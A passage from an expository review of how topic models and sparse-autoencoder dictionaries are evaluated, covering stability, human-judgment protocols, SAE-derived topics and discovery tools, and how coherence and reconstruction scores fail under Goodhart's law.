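Here K is the number of topics, and d is the distance between two ranked lists of words, giving most weight to the top words. The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no words in common. They did the same with each topic's ranking of documents. For the second measurement, they assigned every document to its most probable topic and compared these groups with human labels. One of their scores, the adjusted Rand index, is based on whether each pair of documents is together or apart in both groupings.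 It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

The texts were 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US bills. The study compared LDA with four neural models in 16 combinations of collection, vocabulary size and number of topics. The table shows the results for 50 topics and the larger vocabulary. The contextualized topic model, a neural model that uses document embeddings, is different from the correlated topic model of Chang and colleagues.

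| Model | Distance between word lists, Wikipedia | Distance between document rankings, Wikipedia | Match with labels, Wikipedia | Match with labels, bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Contextualized topic model | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Scholar | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Scholar with distillation | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| D-VAE | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

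LDA was the most stable model in nearly all combinations. It also matched the human labels best overall, clearly on the bills but only slightly on Wikipedia. D-VAE, which had by far the highest NPMI in the 2021 study of coherence scores, had the least stable document rankings in 15 of the 16 combinations.

The distance between word lists probably exaggerates D-VAE's instability. One run produced a weather topic with "storm", "hurricane" and "winds", and another produced one with "dvorak", "dissipation" and "southwestward". A reader might label both "tropical storms", but by this measure they are almost unrelated. Some of the instability came from varying the settings. With good default settings, the neural models became more stable, though LDA was still more stable in most combinations. Combining the topics of ten runs also helped, matching the labels better than the median run in 97% of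 cases.

Existing labels are a doubtful standard for judging exploratory use. As far as Hoyle and colleagues know, the Wikipedia categories were not produced through content analysis. A model that finds a real theme running across several categories is also scored lower for it.

### Inferring a category and applying it

A later protocol does not use existing labels. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) showed people 15 keywords and seven documents from one topic and asked them to name the category. The participants then saw seven other documents, chosen to cover the range of proportions the model gave that topic. They rated how well each document fitted the category from 1 to 5, and then ranked the documents. The topic's score is Kendall's τ, which measures how closely the order given by people's ratings matches the model's order. If the two orders agree on 17 of the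 21 pairs of documents, τ is 0.62.

The study covered eight topics from each of three models (LDA, the contextualized topic model and BERTopic) on each of the same two collections, 48 topics in total. At least four people recruited online judged each topic. LDA's proportions agreed best with people's judgments and BERTopic's agreed worst, with negative correlations for several BERTopic topics. Yet BERTopic had the best word intrusion result in the philosophy of science study by Prouteau and colleagues, so a model can evidently produce clear word lists and still be poor at identifying which documents belong to them. BERTopic is at some disadvantage in the comparison with human judgments, because it puts each document in a single cluster and so may give a low score to a relevant document from another cluster.

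NPMI did not help rank the topics. Its correlation with the human ratings was −0.15 for Wikipedia and 0.01 for the bills, and the results for the human rankings were similar. With only 24 topics per collection, a weak positive correlation could have gone undetected, but a strong one is unlikely.

Language models were given the same test. On single documents, GPT-4o mini was more likely than not to agree with the participants at least as well as a randomly chosen participant did. On Wikipedia, the best language model's ranking of whole topics had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, compared with 0.41 between one person's ranking and everyone else's. On the bills, the correlation between one person's ranking and everyone else's was only 0.09, so no automated score could have done well there.

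The protocol is closer than a coherence score to what a researcher does with a topic. But the participants had no research question of their own. Whether a topic means "healthcare" or "medical research" may matter a great deal to someone who studies lobbying, and the protocol can't show whether a topic captures the distinction that person needs. It also tests topics one at a time, so it doesn't reveal themes the model missed.

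### Topics built from latents

Topic modelers have also begun to use SAEs. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) replace the words of a topic model with latents. They run each document through Gemma 2 9B and count the tokens on which each latent's activation is above the 80th percentile of its nonzero values. They then fit LDA, or one of two newer topic models, to these counts. Each topic is a list of latents, which readers see as published descriptions. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being taken from Africa to America, ordinary LDA and the latent-based version both found a religious topic, but only the latent-based version found topics about race and the poem's historical setting.

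NPMI can't compare a list of words with a list of descriptions, so Zheng and colleagues designed a "topic judge". It picks a random document, takes the main topics that two models assign to it, and asks GPT-4.1 which set better captures the document. After 100 comparisons for each pair of models, each model gets an Elo score, as in chess, based on its wins and losses. The average score is 1,500, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons.

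The study covered eight collections, and the judge saw topics either as lists or as one-sentence summaries. Models built on latents beat word-based models in 42 of 48 comparisons. They won 22 of the 24 comparisons that used summaries for both, so a possible preference for descriptions over bare words can't be the whole explanation. The latent-based models lost mainly on the bills, where precise keywords worked better than the latents' vaguer descriptions.

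Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the coherence of each topic from 1 to 3. The table compares these ratings with the Elo scores for lists on two of the collections.

| Model | Coherence, Wikipedia | Elo, Wikipedia | Coherence, stories | Elo, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 2.97 | 1,443 | 2.53 | 1,385 |
| BERTopic with latents | 2.76 | 1,549 | 2.61 | 1,731 |
| LDA | 2.83 | 1,575 | 2.63 | 1,545 |
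| LDA with latents | 2.77 | 1,641 | 2.78 | 1,813 |
| Embedded topic model | 2.72 | 1,559 | 2.55 | 1,538 |
| Embedded topic model with latents | 2.79 | 1,641 | 2.65 | 1,808 |
| D-VAE | 2.93 | 1,304 | 1.77 | 918 |
| FASTopic | 2.89 | 1,288 | 2.33 | 1,263 |

On Wikipedia, BERTopic had the most coherent topics but would lose to its latent-based version in about 65% of comparisons. D-VAE ranked second on coherence and second to last with the judge. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between coherence and the judge's scores was about −0.5 on Wikipedia and 0.98 on the stories. Eight models are too few to take the negative value seriously, but the correlations probably differ because the coherence ratings on Wikipedia were all between 2.72 and 2.97, whereas some topics from the stories were very incoherent. Coherence again separated good models from bad ones but did not show which of the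 good ones were better.

The judge's preferences were similar to people's. When 68 participants ranked the same kinds of topics from Wikipedia and a collection of poems, the resulting Elo scores had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 with the judge's.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether latents lead to new topics or only to better descriptions of old ones. On Wikipedia and the bills, over 70% of the topics from LDA with latents had a correlation of at least 0.5 across documents with an ordinary LDA topic. On the poems and short Reddit comments, almost none did. They call the topics below that threshold new, and the judge's verdicts suggest that many are useful. But a meaningless topic would also have a low correlation with every ordinary LDA topic, so this alone is weak evidence of discovery.

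Girrbach and Akata, who derived the SAE loss from a topic model, turned an SAE into topics more directly. They gave each of its 3,072 latents a word distribution, then merged similar latents into any desired number of topics. They compared these topics with those of eight neural topic models on five text collections, using a language model as the judge. At 50 topics, the judge found 54% of the intruders in the SAE's topics and 45% in the next-best model's, while guessing would have found 17%. At 500 topics, it found 40% and 32%. The SAE's topics were also the second most diverse. On three image collections, the SAE again had the most coherent topics, but its lead on intrusion at 50 topics was negligible and several other models had more diverse topics.

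The comparison left out LDA, which had beaten neural models on stability and on agreement with people, so it can't show that SAE topics are better than what practitioners usually use. Coherence and diversity also don't measure whether the topics would help anyone. Girrbach and Akata's own application is better evidence of that. In 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints, their topics showed domestic scenes becoming less common after about 1804 and landscapes becoming more common in the 20th century. These trends are plausible, but an art historian would have to judge whether they were already known and whether the topics missed a more important change.

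### Searching text for surprises

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toolkit for work a safety team might do. It runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B and records the highest strength each latent reaches. To compare two collections, it calculates the share of documents in each where a latent fires, then lists the latents whose shares differ most.

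For example, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the user's question 20 percentage points more often than nine other chatbots. A language model confirmed the difference by reading the answers directly. The differences proposed using the SAE were larger on average than those from two methods that used only language models and cost two to eight times as much.

The toolkit also looks for pairs of latents that occur together unexpectedly. It keeps pairs that have high normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) but dissimilar descriptions, which excludes pairs such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The toolkit recovered the combinations, while a language model given the texts in ten random orders found them in only some of those orders.

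Their best example comes from the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. The toolkit linked mathematical prompts to a latent for "hope" in the answers, which came from the sentence "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to add this sentence to mathematical answers. It also did so for some coding questions, especially ones with several parts and a named character. This is a real discovery, since an experiment that didn't depend on the SAE confirmed it, and the language-model baseline had missed it.

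The hidden combinations are one of the few tests in this literature for what a method misses, but there were only a handful and the researchers chose them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit can identify only what its latents represent, and that absorption also affects it. In retrieval tests, it worked best on text similar to the chatbot conversations used to train the SAE. Someone exploring an unusual archive therefore has more reason to worry that it will miss something.

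### A retrieval agent without a dictionary

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether a trained dictionary finds anything that a search through stored activations would not. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. To interpret a new activation a, a language-model agent looks up the most similar stored ones, reads their texts and guesses a shared theme. It averages the matching activations into a direction u of length 1, removes that direction and searches again with what is left:

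a′ = a − (a · u)u

If the theme no longer appears in the search results, the agent accepts it and looks for the next one.

For 200 bills and 200 Wikipedia passages with human-annotated concepts, each method had to name five main concepts from a passage's average activation. The paper reports that the agent's coverage, the extent to which its five answers included the main concepts, was 1.9 times that of a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents and 1.6 times that of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A second test used 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word or a close relative in 80% of attempts, the agent in 73% and the SAE in 51%.

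This is the most direct evidence against SAEs as discovery tools, but the comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage. Averaging the activations can keep the SAE from detecting a concept. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2, and its score is 10 on one token of a 20-token passage and 0 on the others. Its score on the average activation is 0.5, so it stays off. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the highest strength over all tokens. The SAE's answers also depended on published descriptions, which Balasubramanian and Feizi found were often vague. When the agent at first did badly on the bills, they added legal documents to its database. They rightly count this flexibility as an advantage of the method, but the SAE had no equivalent second attempt.

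The two methods also suit different jobs. The agent may take up to 25 steps for one activation, so exploring one activation from each of the 32,000 bills could take 800,000 steps. An SAE needs one pass through each document, after which the researcher can compare its latents across the whole collection.

### The argument for discovery

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs' poor results on labeled tasks are weak evidence about their value for exploration. Probing and steering start with a concept that someone can already name, and there are many good ways to act on one. Exploration is meant to find the concept, and the competing methods are less suited to listing candidates. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have said in advance which concept would answer the question. For example, an editor may be familiar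 with surprise but not know that it makes people click on headlines.

Their main example is their own earlier study of hypothesis generation. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected latents that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and described them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful than those from the other methods.

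They also argue that unreliable latents are tolerable in exploration. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, the researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the SAE. A wrong idea will fail this test, whereas an unreliable latent does direct harm when used for detection or steering.

That argument covers false discoveries but not missed ones. Suppose half of all headlines are surprising, surprise adds 30 clicks, and the latent fires on only half of the surprising headlines. A third of the headlines in the group where it doesn't fire are then surprising, so that group averages 10 extra clicks, and the apparent effect falls from 30 to 20. A less important concept that has a reliable latent and an effect of 25 will rank above surprise. The later check will confirm that concept, and nobody will look at surprise.

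These studies don't show that a dictionary finds the most important concepts in a collection, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Retraining an SAE with a new seed changes many of its latents, so a second run could suggest different hypotheses. Peng and colleagues also attribute the weak probing results to reconstructions containing less information than the original activations. This loss limits discovery too, because a researcher can't find a concept that the dictionary has dropped.

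Peng and colleagues discuss two other objections. Some researchers may think the most important problems, such as controlling a model's behavior, involve known concepts. Others may find the division too sharp, since better selection of latents has already improved steering. Omissions seem to matter more for someone who wants to rely on the results, and neither objection concerns them.

### A more representative test

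None of these studies compares dictionaries by reconstruction, or topic models by perplexity, in its main results. Zheng and colleagues report perplexity only to check the fluency of text they produced by steering. Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent can compute a reconstruction error, but they instruct it to treat this as a side metric and not to use it to decide whether to accept a concept. These studies therefore don't show whether a dictionary with a better reconstruction score is better for exploration.

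A representative test would begin with people who have a question and know the material, such as historians with an archive or auditors with a model's chat logs. Some would use a dictionary, and others LDA, a retrieval agent or a language model alone. Experts who don't know which tool produced a finding would then judge whether it is true, new and relevant to the question.

Omissions need a separate check, such as having a second team code a random sample of the texts by hand without seeing any tool's output. Hoyle and colleagues planned a similar comparison in 2022, with experts doing a traditional content analysis from scratch. The overlap between the tool's themes and the coders' themes would also give a rough estimate of how many both had missed, by the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If the tool finds 40 valid themes, the coders find 30, and 20 are on both lists,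 the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, and the tool has found two-thirds of them. The true share is probably lower, because obvious themes are likely to be on both lists.

Repeating the study with several dictionaries of equal L0 but different reconstruction scores would show whether better reconstruction reveals more themes. Each dictionary would need more than one random seed.

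## What happens when a score becomes the target

A study of that kind would take months, so researchers usually guide their work on new methods with a score that a computer can produce in minutes. This can make the score a less reliable measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues asked whether the law applied to coherence scores, starting with how developers used them.

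### A survey of forty topic-model papers

Hoyle and colleagues went through the references of an existing survey of neural topic models. They kept papers that introduced a model, mentioned interpretability and compared the new topics with those of an earlier model. All forty of these papers claimed better coherence, and none included a systematic human evaluation. Other checks were also rare:

| Practice | Papers |
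|---|---|
| Tuned every model in the comparison | 5 (13%) |
| Named the reference corpus for coherence | 10 (28%) |
| Used several runs or a significance test | 11 (28%) |
| Prepared the text inconsistently across datasets | 12 (30%) |
| Left the search for settings unclear | 16 (40%) |

The percentages have different denominators because some items did not apply to every paper. A developer who tunes only the new model gives it an advantage unrelated to its design. If a paper doesn't name its reference corpus, nobody can recompute its NPMI with confidence. Six papers referred to code by Lau and colleagues, but this doesn't identify the corpus, because the code uses Wikipedia by default while the accompanying paper recommends text from the same source as the topics. Several others counted words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a version of NPMI that nobody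 had checked against human judgments.

All forty papers reported success partly because people seldom publish a new model that scores worse than existing ones. Any one of these claims is therefore weak evidence, though it may still be true. A reader could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model, more tuning, a lucky run or a different way of calculating the score.

### Topic models trained on coherence

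Some developers went further and made coherence part of the training. NPMI is awkward for this because it requires lookups in a large corpus and has no useful gradient. Ding, Nallapati and Xiang (2018), in *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling*, therefore used a substitute computed from word vectors. It averages the vectors of a topic's words, weighted by their importance in the topic, and measures how close the words are to that average. Training rewards this closeness as well as good prediction. The table shows results for 50 topics from newsgroup posts.

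| Model | Perplexity | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 728 | 0.17 |
| Neural baseline | 780 | 0.18 |
| Neural baseline trained on the substitute | 775 | 0.28 |
| ProdLDA, an earlier neural model | 1,172 | 0.28 |

NPMI rose by more than half, and perplexity, which measures prediction, did not get worse. On a large collection of New York Times articles, however, the substitute score rose clearly while NPMI hardly improved. About 58,000 of the 140,000 words in that vocabulary were names of people, places and the like, and Ding and colleagues suspect the two scores treat names differently.

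On 300 topics that people had rated for a 2013 study, the substitute also correlated with the ratings about as well as NPMI did. This is some evidence that it matches human judgment, but those topics predate models trained on coherence, so we can't tell from the ratings whether it would still match after such training.

*Neural Topic Model with Reinforcement Learning* (Gui, Leng and colleagues, 2019) uses coherence as a reward. The system repeatedly selects 2,000 words, and a neural topic model learns from those words alone. The reward makes the system more likely to select words from coherent topics and less likely to select words that many topics share. The paper uses the same coherence measure, C_V computed from Wikipedia, for both the reward and the final evaluation.

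The new model had the highest C_V in all four comparisons (two collections, each modeled with 30 and then 50 topics) and the lowest perplexity in three. Part of the C_V gain came from selecting the vocabulary. When LDA used the selected vocabulary for 30 topics from the newsgroup posts, its C_V rose from 0.503 to 0.522, but its perplexity worsened from 1,213 to 1,452.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether their topics could identify a post's newsgroup, a task they had not trained the model for. A classifier given only a post's 30 topic features was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 41.2% for LDA and at most 37.5% for the two other neural models. When the classifier also received word frequencies, the advantage over LDA shrank to less than one percentage point (83.0% against 82.2%). The topics therefore carried more information about the newsgroups than the other models' topics did,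 but this doesn't show that each topic is readable, because the classifier uses all of them at once.

Without the reward, the model's coherence fell rapidly after ten passes through the data, so a model trained only to reconstruct documents can lose coherence as training continues. Neither study shows that training on coherence caused harm, and both found gains on at least one other measure. They do not establish whether people would find the new topics clearer.

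Developers continued to train on coherence after the 2021 critique. *Diversity-Aware Coherence Loss for Improving Neural Topic Models* (2023) puts NPMI itself and a diversity term into the training loss. Without such a term, a model could maximize its average NPMI by repeating its most coherent topic. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) still recommends automated coherence with a large external corpus, citing the 2014 validation by Lau and colleagues.

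### Reporting habits in dictionary papers

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early study of SAEs for language models, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported finding no satisfactory single metric to guide their work. They first tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data, a measure close to minimum description length. It generally did not match their impression of which latents were interpretable, and an SAE with an L0 in the hundreds could score better than a sparser one because its reconstruction error was lower. They settled on four guides: inspecting latents by hand, checking how many latents fired and how often, reconstruction loss, and small artificial models with known concepts.

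Later papers compared designs mainly on the sparsity-fidelity frontier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues presented Gated SAEs as a Pareto improvement, meaning that they reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. The TopK and JumpReLU papers also emphasized the frontier. All three papers included other evidence, but the human ratings for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs were inconclusive.

The frontier can be badly misleading, as a team at Anthropic discovered when it tried to prevent shrinkage. The team replaced the L1 penalty on a latent's strength f with

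(A/B) tanh(Bf)

For small f, the tanh penalty rises at the same rate as an L1 penalty, but it levels off for large f, so weakening a strong latent barely reduces the penalty. In the earlier shrinkage example, the L1 penalty reduced the strength from its correct value of 1 to 0.5. With A = 1 and B = 4, the tanh penalty would reduce it only to about 0.999.

According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, the new SAEs had a better combination of L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to many latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. It could not fix the problem, so it set the method aside. If the team had looked only at L0 and loss recovered, it would have adopted the less interpretable dictionaries.

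The penalty may not have been the whole problem. Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* describes a training recipe that combines a tanh penalty with JumpReLU thresholds and a small extra penalty that prevents latents from becoming permanently inactive. It gives no evidence on how readable the latents are.

In an April 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described several changes intended to lower the SAE loss. They also warned that this loss is imperfectly related to the usefulness of the latents, and that the relation may break down at sufficient scale.

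Two papers from 2026 still give reconstruction a prominent place in their evaluations, though they can't show how common this is. One of them, *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), trained SAEs on image generators and evaluated reconstruction and sparsity "as indicators of interpretability". As the dictionary grew from 8,192 latents to 262,144, mean squared error fell from 0.0927 to 0.0056. The share of latents whose average strength exceeded a fixed threshold also fell, from 6.32% to 0.39%, but the number of these latents rose from about 518 to about 1,022. The larger dictionary looks sparser only because the score divides this number by the dictionary's size.

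The CASL paper supplements these numbers with other tests. The researchers chose a medium-sized dictionary and tested whether its latents identify labeled concepts such as "smiling". Accuracy was 66% to 76% with one latent per concept and 82% to 99% with 16, compared with 50% for guessing. They also measured how much an image's other attributes changed when they edited one.

The second paper, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from an Alibaba team that released SAEs for three Qwen3 language models. The team chose the JumpReLU design partly because earlier work had found it slightly better on the frontier, so the frontier influenced which SAEs other researchers will receive. Their main evaluation measures explained variance and the increase in the language model's loss at two levels of L0. The higher L0 had little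 effect on explained variance but generally led to a smaller increase in loss.

The paper describes the explained variance as evidence that the SAEs are effective overall. For attention outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably than the smaller one, and the paper suggests feature splitting and absorption as possible reasons. In a practical test, selected latents steered the models toward refusing requests.

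### Four ways a score can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which need different remedies:

- Regressional: the score equals the true quality plus noise, so choosing the highest score also favors lucky noise.
- Extremal: selection leads to unusually high scores, where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds.
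- Causal: something raises the score without raising the quality, even though the two normally go together.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals manipulates the score.

**Noise.** Suppose a team trains ten equally good dictionaries and tests each one once. The score has a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021, as TPP with 50 latents did in Chanin's repeated runs. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of ten results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

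1.54 × 0.021 = 0.032

The winner would score about 0.126 and appear a third better than average, although all ten are the same. The best of a hundred would appear more than 50% better than average. If the team tested the winner again, its expected score would be 0.094.

The choice does no harm here because all ten are equally good. If the dictionaries do differ, selection helps, but by less than the score suggests. When real differences and noise have the same variance, about half of the winner's lead is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The correction requires estimating the noise from repeated runs, but only 11 of the 40 topic-model papers used several runs or a significance test.

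Other kinds of error are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the score is extremely far from the true goal. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops this classification without assuming that the error is independent of the goal. Dropping that assumption is more realistic for dictionaries, because absorption improves the score while damaging the latents.

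A score can stop tracking quality at extreme values, outside the range where people have checked it. This may have happened to NPMI when a neural topic model scored well above that range. The tanh episode may be similar. A better frontier may be a reasonable sign of quality among SAEs with an L1 penalty, but it wasn't for the kind of dictionary that the tanh penalty produced.

Improving a score may not improve interpretability if the two are correlated but the first doesn't cause the second. The mathematics of absorption gives the best evidence for this mechanism. Sparser codes are often easier to read, but when a latent for "pig" takes over cases from "mammal", L0 (the number of active latents) falls without either latent becoming clearer. The results of Ding and colleagues on New York Times articles also fit. Closeness between word vectors usually goes with higher NPMI, but increasing that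 closeness hardly changed NPMI.

This mechanism can be hard to recognize from scores alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models that score a language model's answers, gives an example in which long answers tend to be good because having more to say leads to both length and quality. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better, and in the data this looks much like selecting for noise. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing one thing deliberately. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE, for instance, its automated interpretability score stayed the same, so that score can't depend on whether the directions are right.

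None of the evidence here shows anyone deliberately gaming a score. Untuned baselines and missing details favor the new method, but they can also result from haste or habit. An SAE that lowers its loss through absorption isn't gaming the score either, because it has no goal of its own.

### The argument over benchmarks

One response to such frequent failures is to rely less on scores. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to rely on standard metrics. They cite the tanh episode, in which summary statistics looked promising until people examined the latents. They object mainly to papers that define a metric and measure it carefully without showing that it tracks the property of interest.

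"Reflections on Qualitative Research" compares interpretability with early biology, where cells were discovered long before doctors could use white blood cell counts. A single number is useful for choosing between a few well-understood hypotheses, but a new field doesn't yet know which hypotheses to consider. The essay recommends looking for patterns too detailed to be noise or an artifact of the method, like the first cells seen through a microscope.

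Olah and Jermyn still support quantitative work where it is appropriate, and they admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work. Five months later, the August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a note on interpretability evaluations for dictionaries.

Olah and Jermyn also say that researchers must rule out other causes of an impressive pattern. For SAEs, researchers can do this by training dictionaries on random networks for comparison.

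One argument for benchmarks is that a strong result gives people a reason to look at an unfamiliar method. Without a common test, well-known groups attract attention whatever they publish, while outsiders have to justify every assumption before anyone tries their ideas. Benchmarks can also challenge popular methods, as AxBench did when simple prompting beat SAEs at steering. But they can encourage researchers to make small improvements to existing methods rather than do more original work.

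Topic modeling supports part of each argument. Word intrusion, a quantitative test, exposed the weakness of perplexity, which looking at selected topics had not done. The automated scores that followed became a routine way to claim progress, and for years developers did not check them against human judgments. Benchmarks seem worth keeping, but a good result should lead researchers to examine a dictionary closely rather than skip that step.

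### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy, which deals with noise, is for a team to choose a dictionary using one set of data and random seeds, then report its score on another. In the example of ten identical dictionaries, this would remove the entire false gain of 0.032. If a team hasn't run this second test, reporting how many dictionaries it tried would help readers judge the result.

Measuring the same score again can't reveal its systematic errors, so researchers also need a held-out metric, one they did not use for training or selection. For example, Ding and colleagues' substitute alone would have suggested a clear improvement on the New York Times articles. The held-out metric must also have different weaknesses from the original score. NPMI is a poor check on C_V because both depend on the same kind of word counts. Similarly, automated interpretability is a poor check on reconstruction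 when choosing a dictionary's width, because both tend to favor wider dictionaries.

Rotating the tasks in a benchmark makes it harder to tune a method to them, whether deliberately or not. The uneven probing results in *Shaped SAEs* suggest that such tuning is a real risk. However, rotation means that scores from different years are no longer comparable. Organizers could reduce this problem by running a few older dictionaries on every new set of tasks. Rotation would not help if all the tasks shared a flaw, such as rewarding any dictionary with enough latents to choose from.

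Human validation is most useful when a new type of method appears or scores rise above the range that people have checked, and not every paper needs it. Using the earlier estimate of 390 ratings per dictionary, comparing two dictionaries at two minutes per rating would take 26 hours. That is feasible for a major release or a proposed new standard design, but rating fifty small variants of a design would take far longer.

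The raters should also resemble the people who will use the results. Hoyle and colleagues argue that evaluations should start from users' needs, so they based the tests in their 2022 study on content analysis. Even suitable raters would miss absorption unless they also saw texts about mammals on which the "mammal" latent does not activate.
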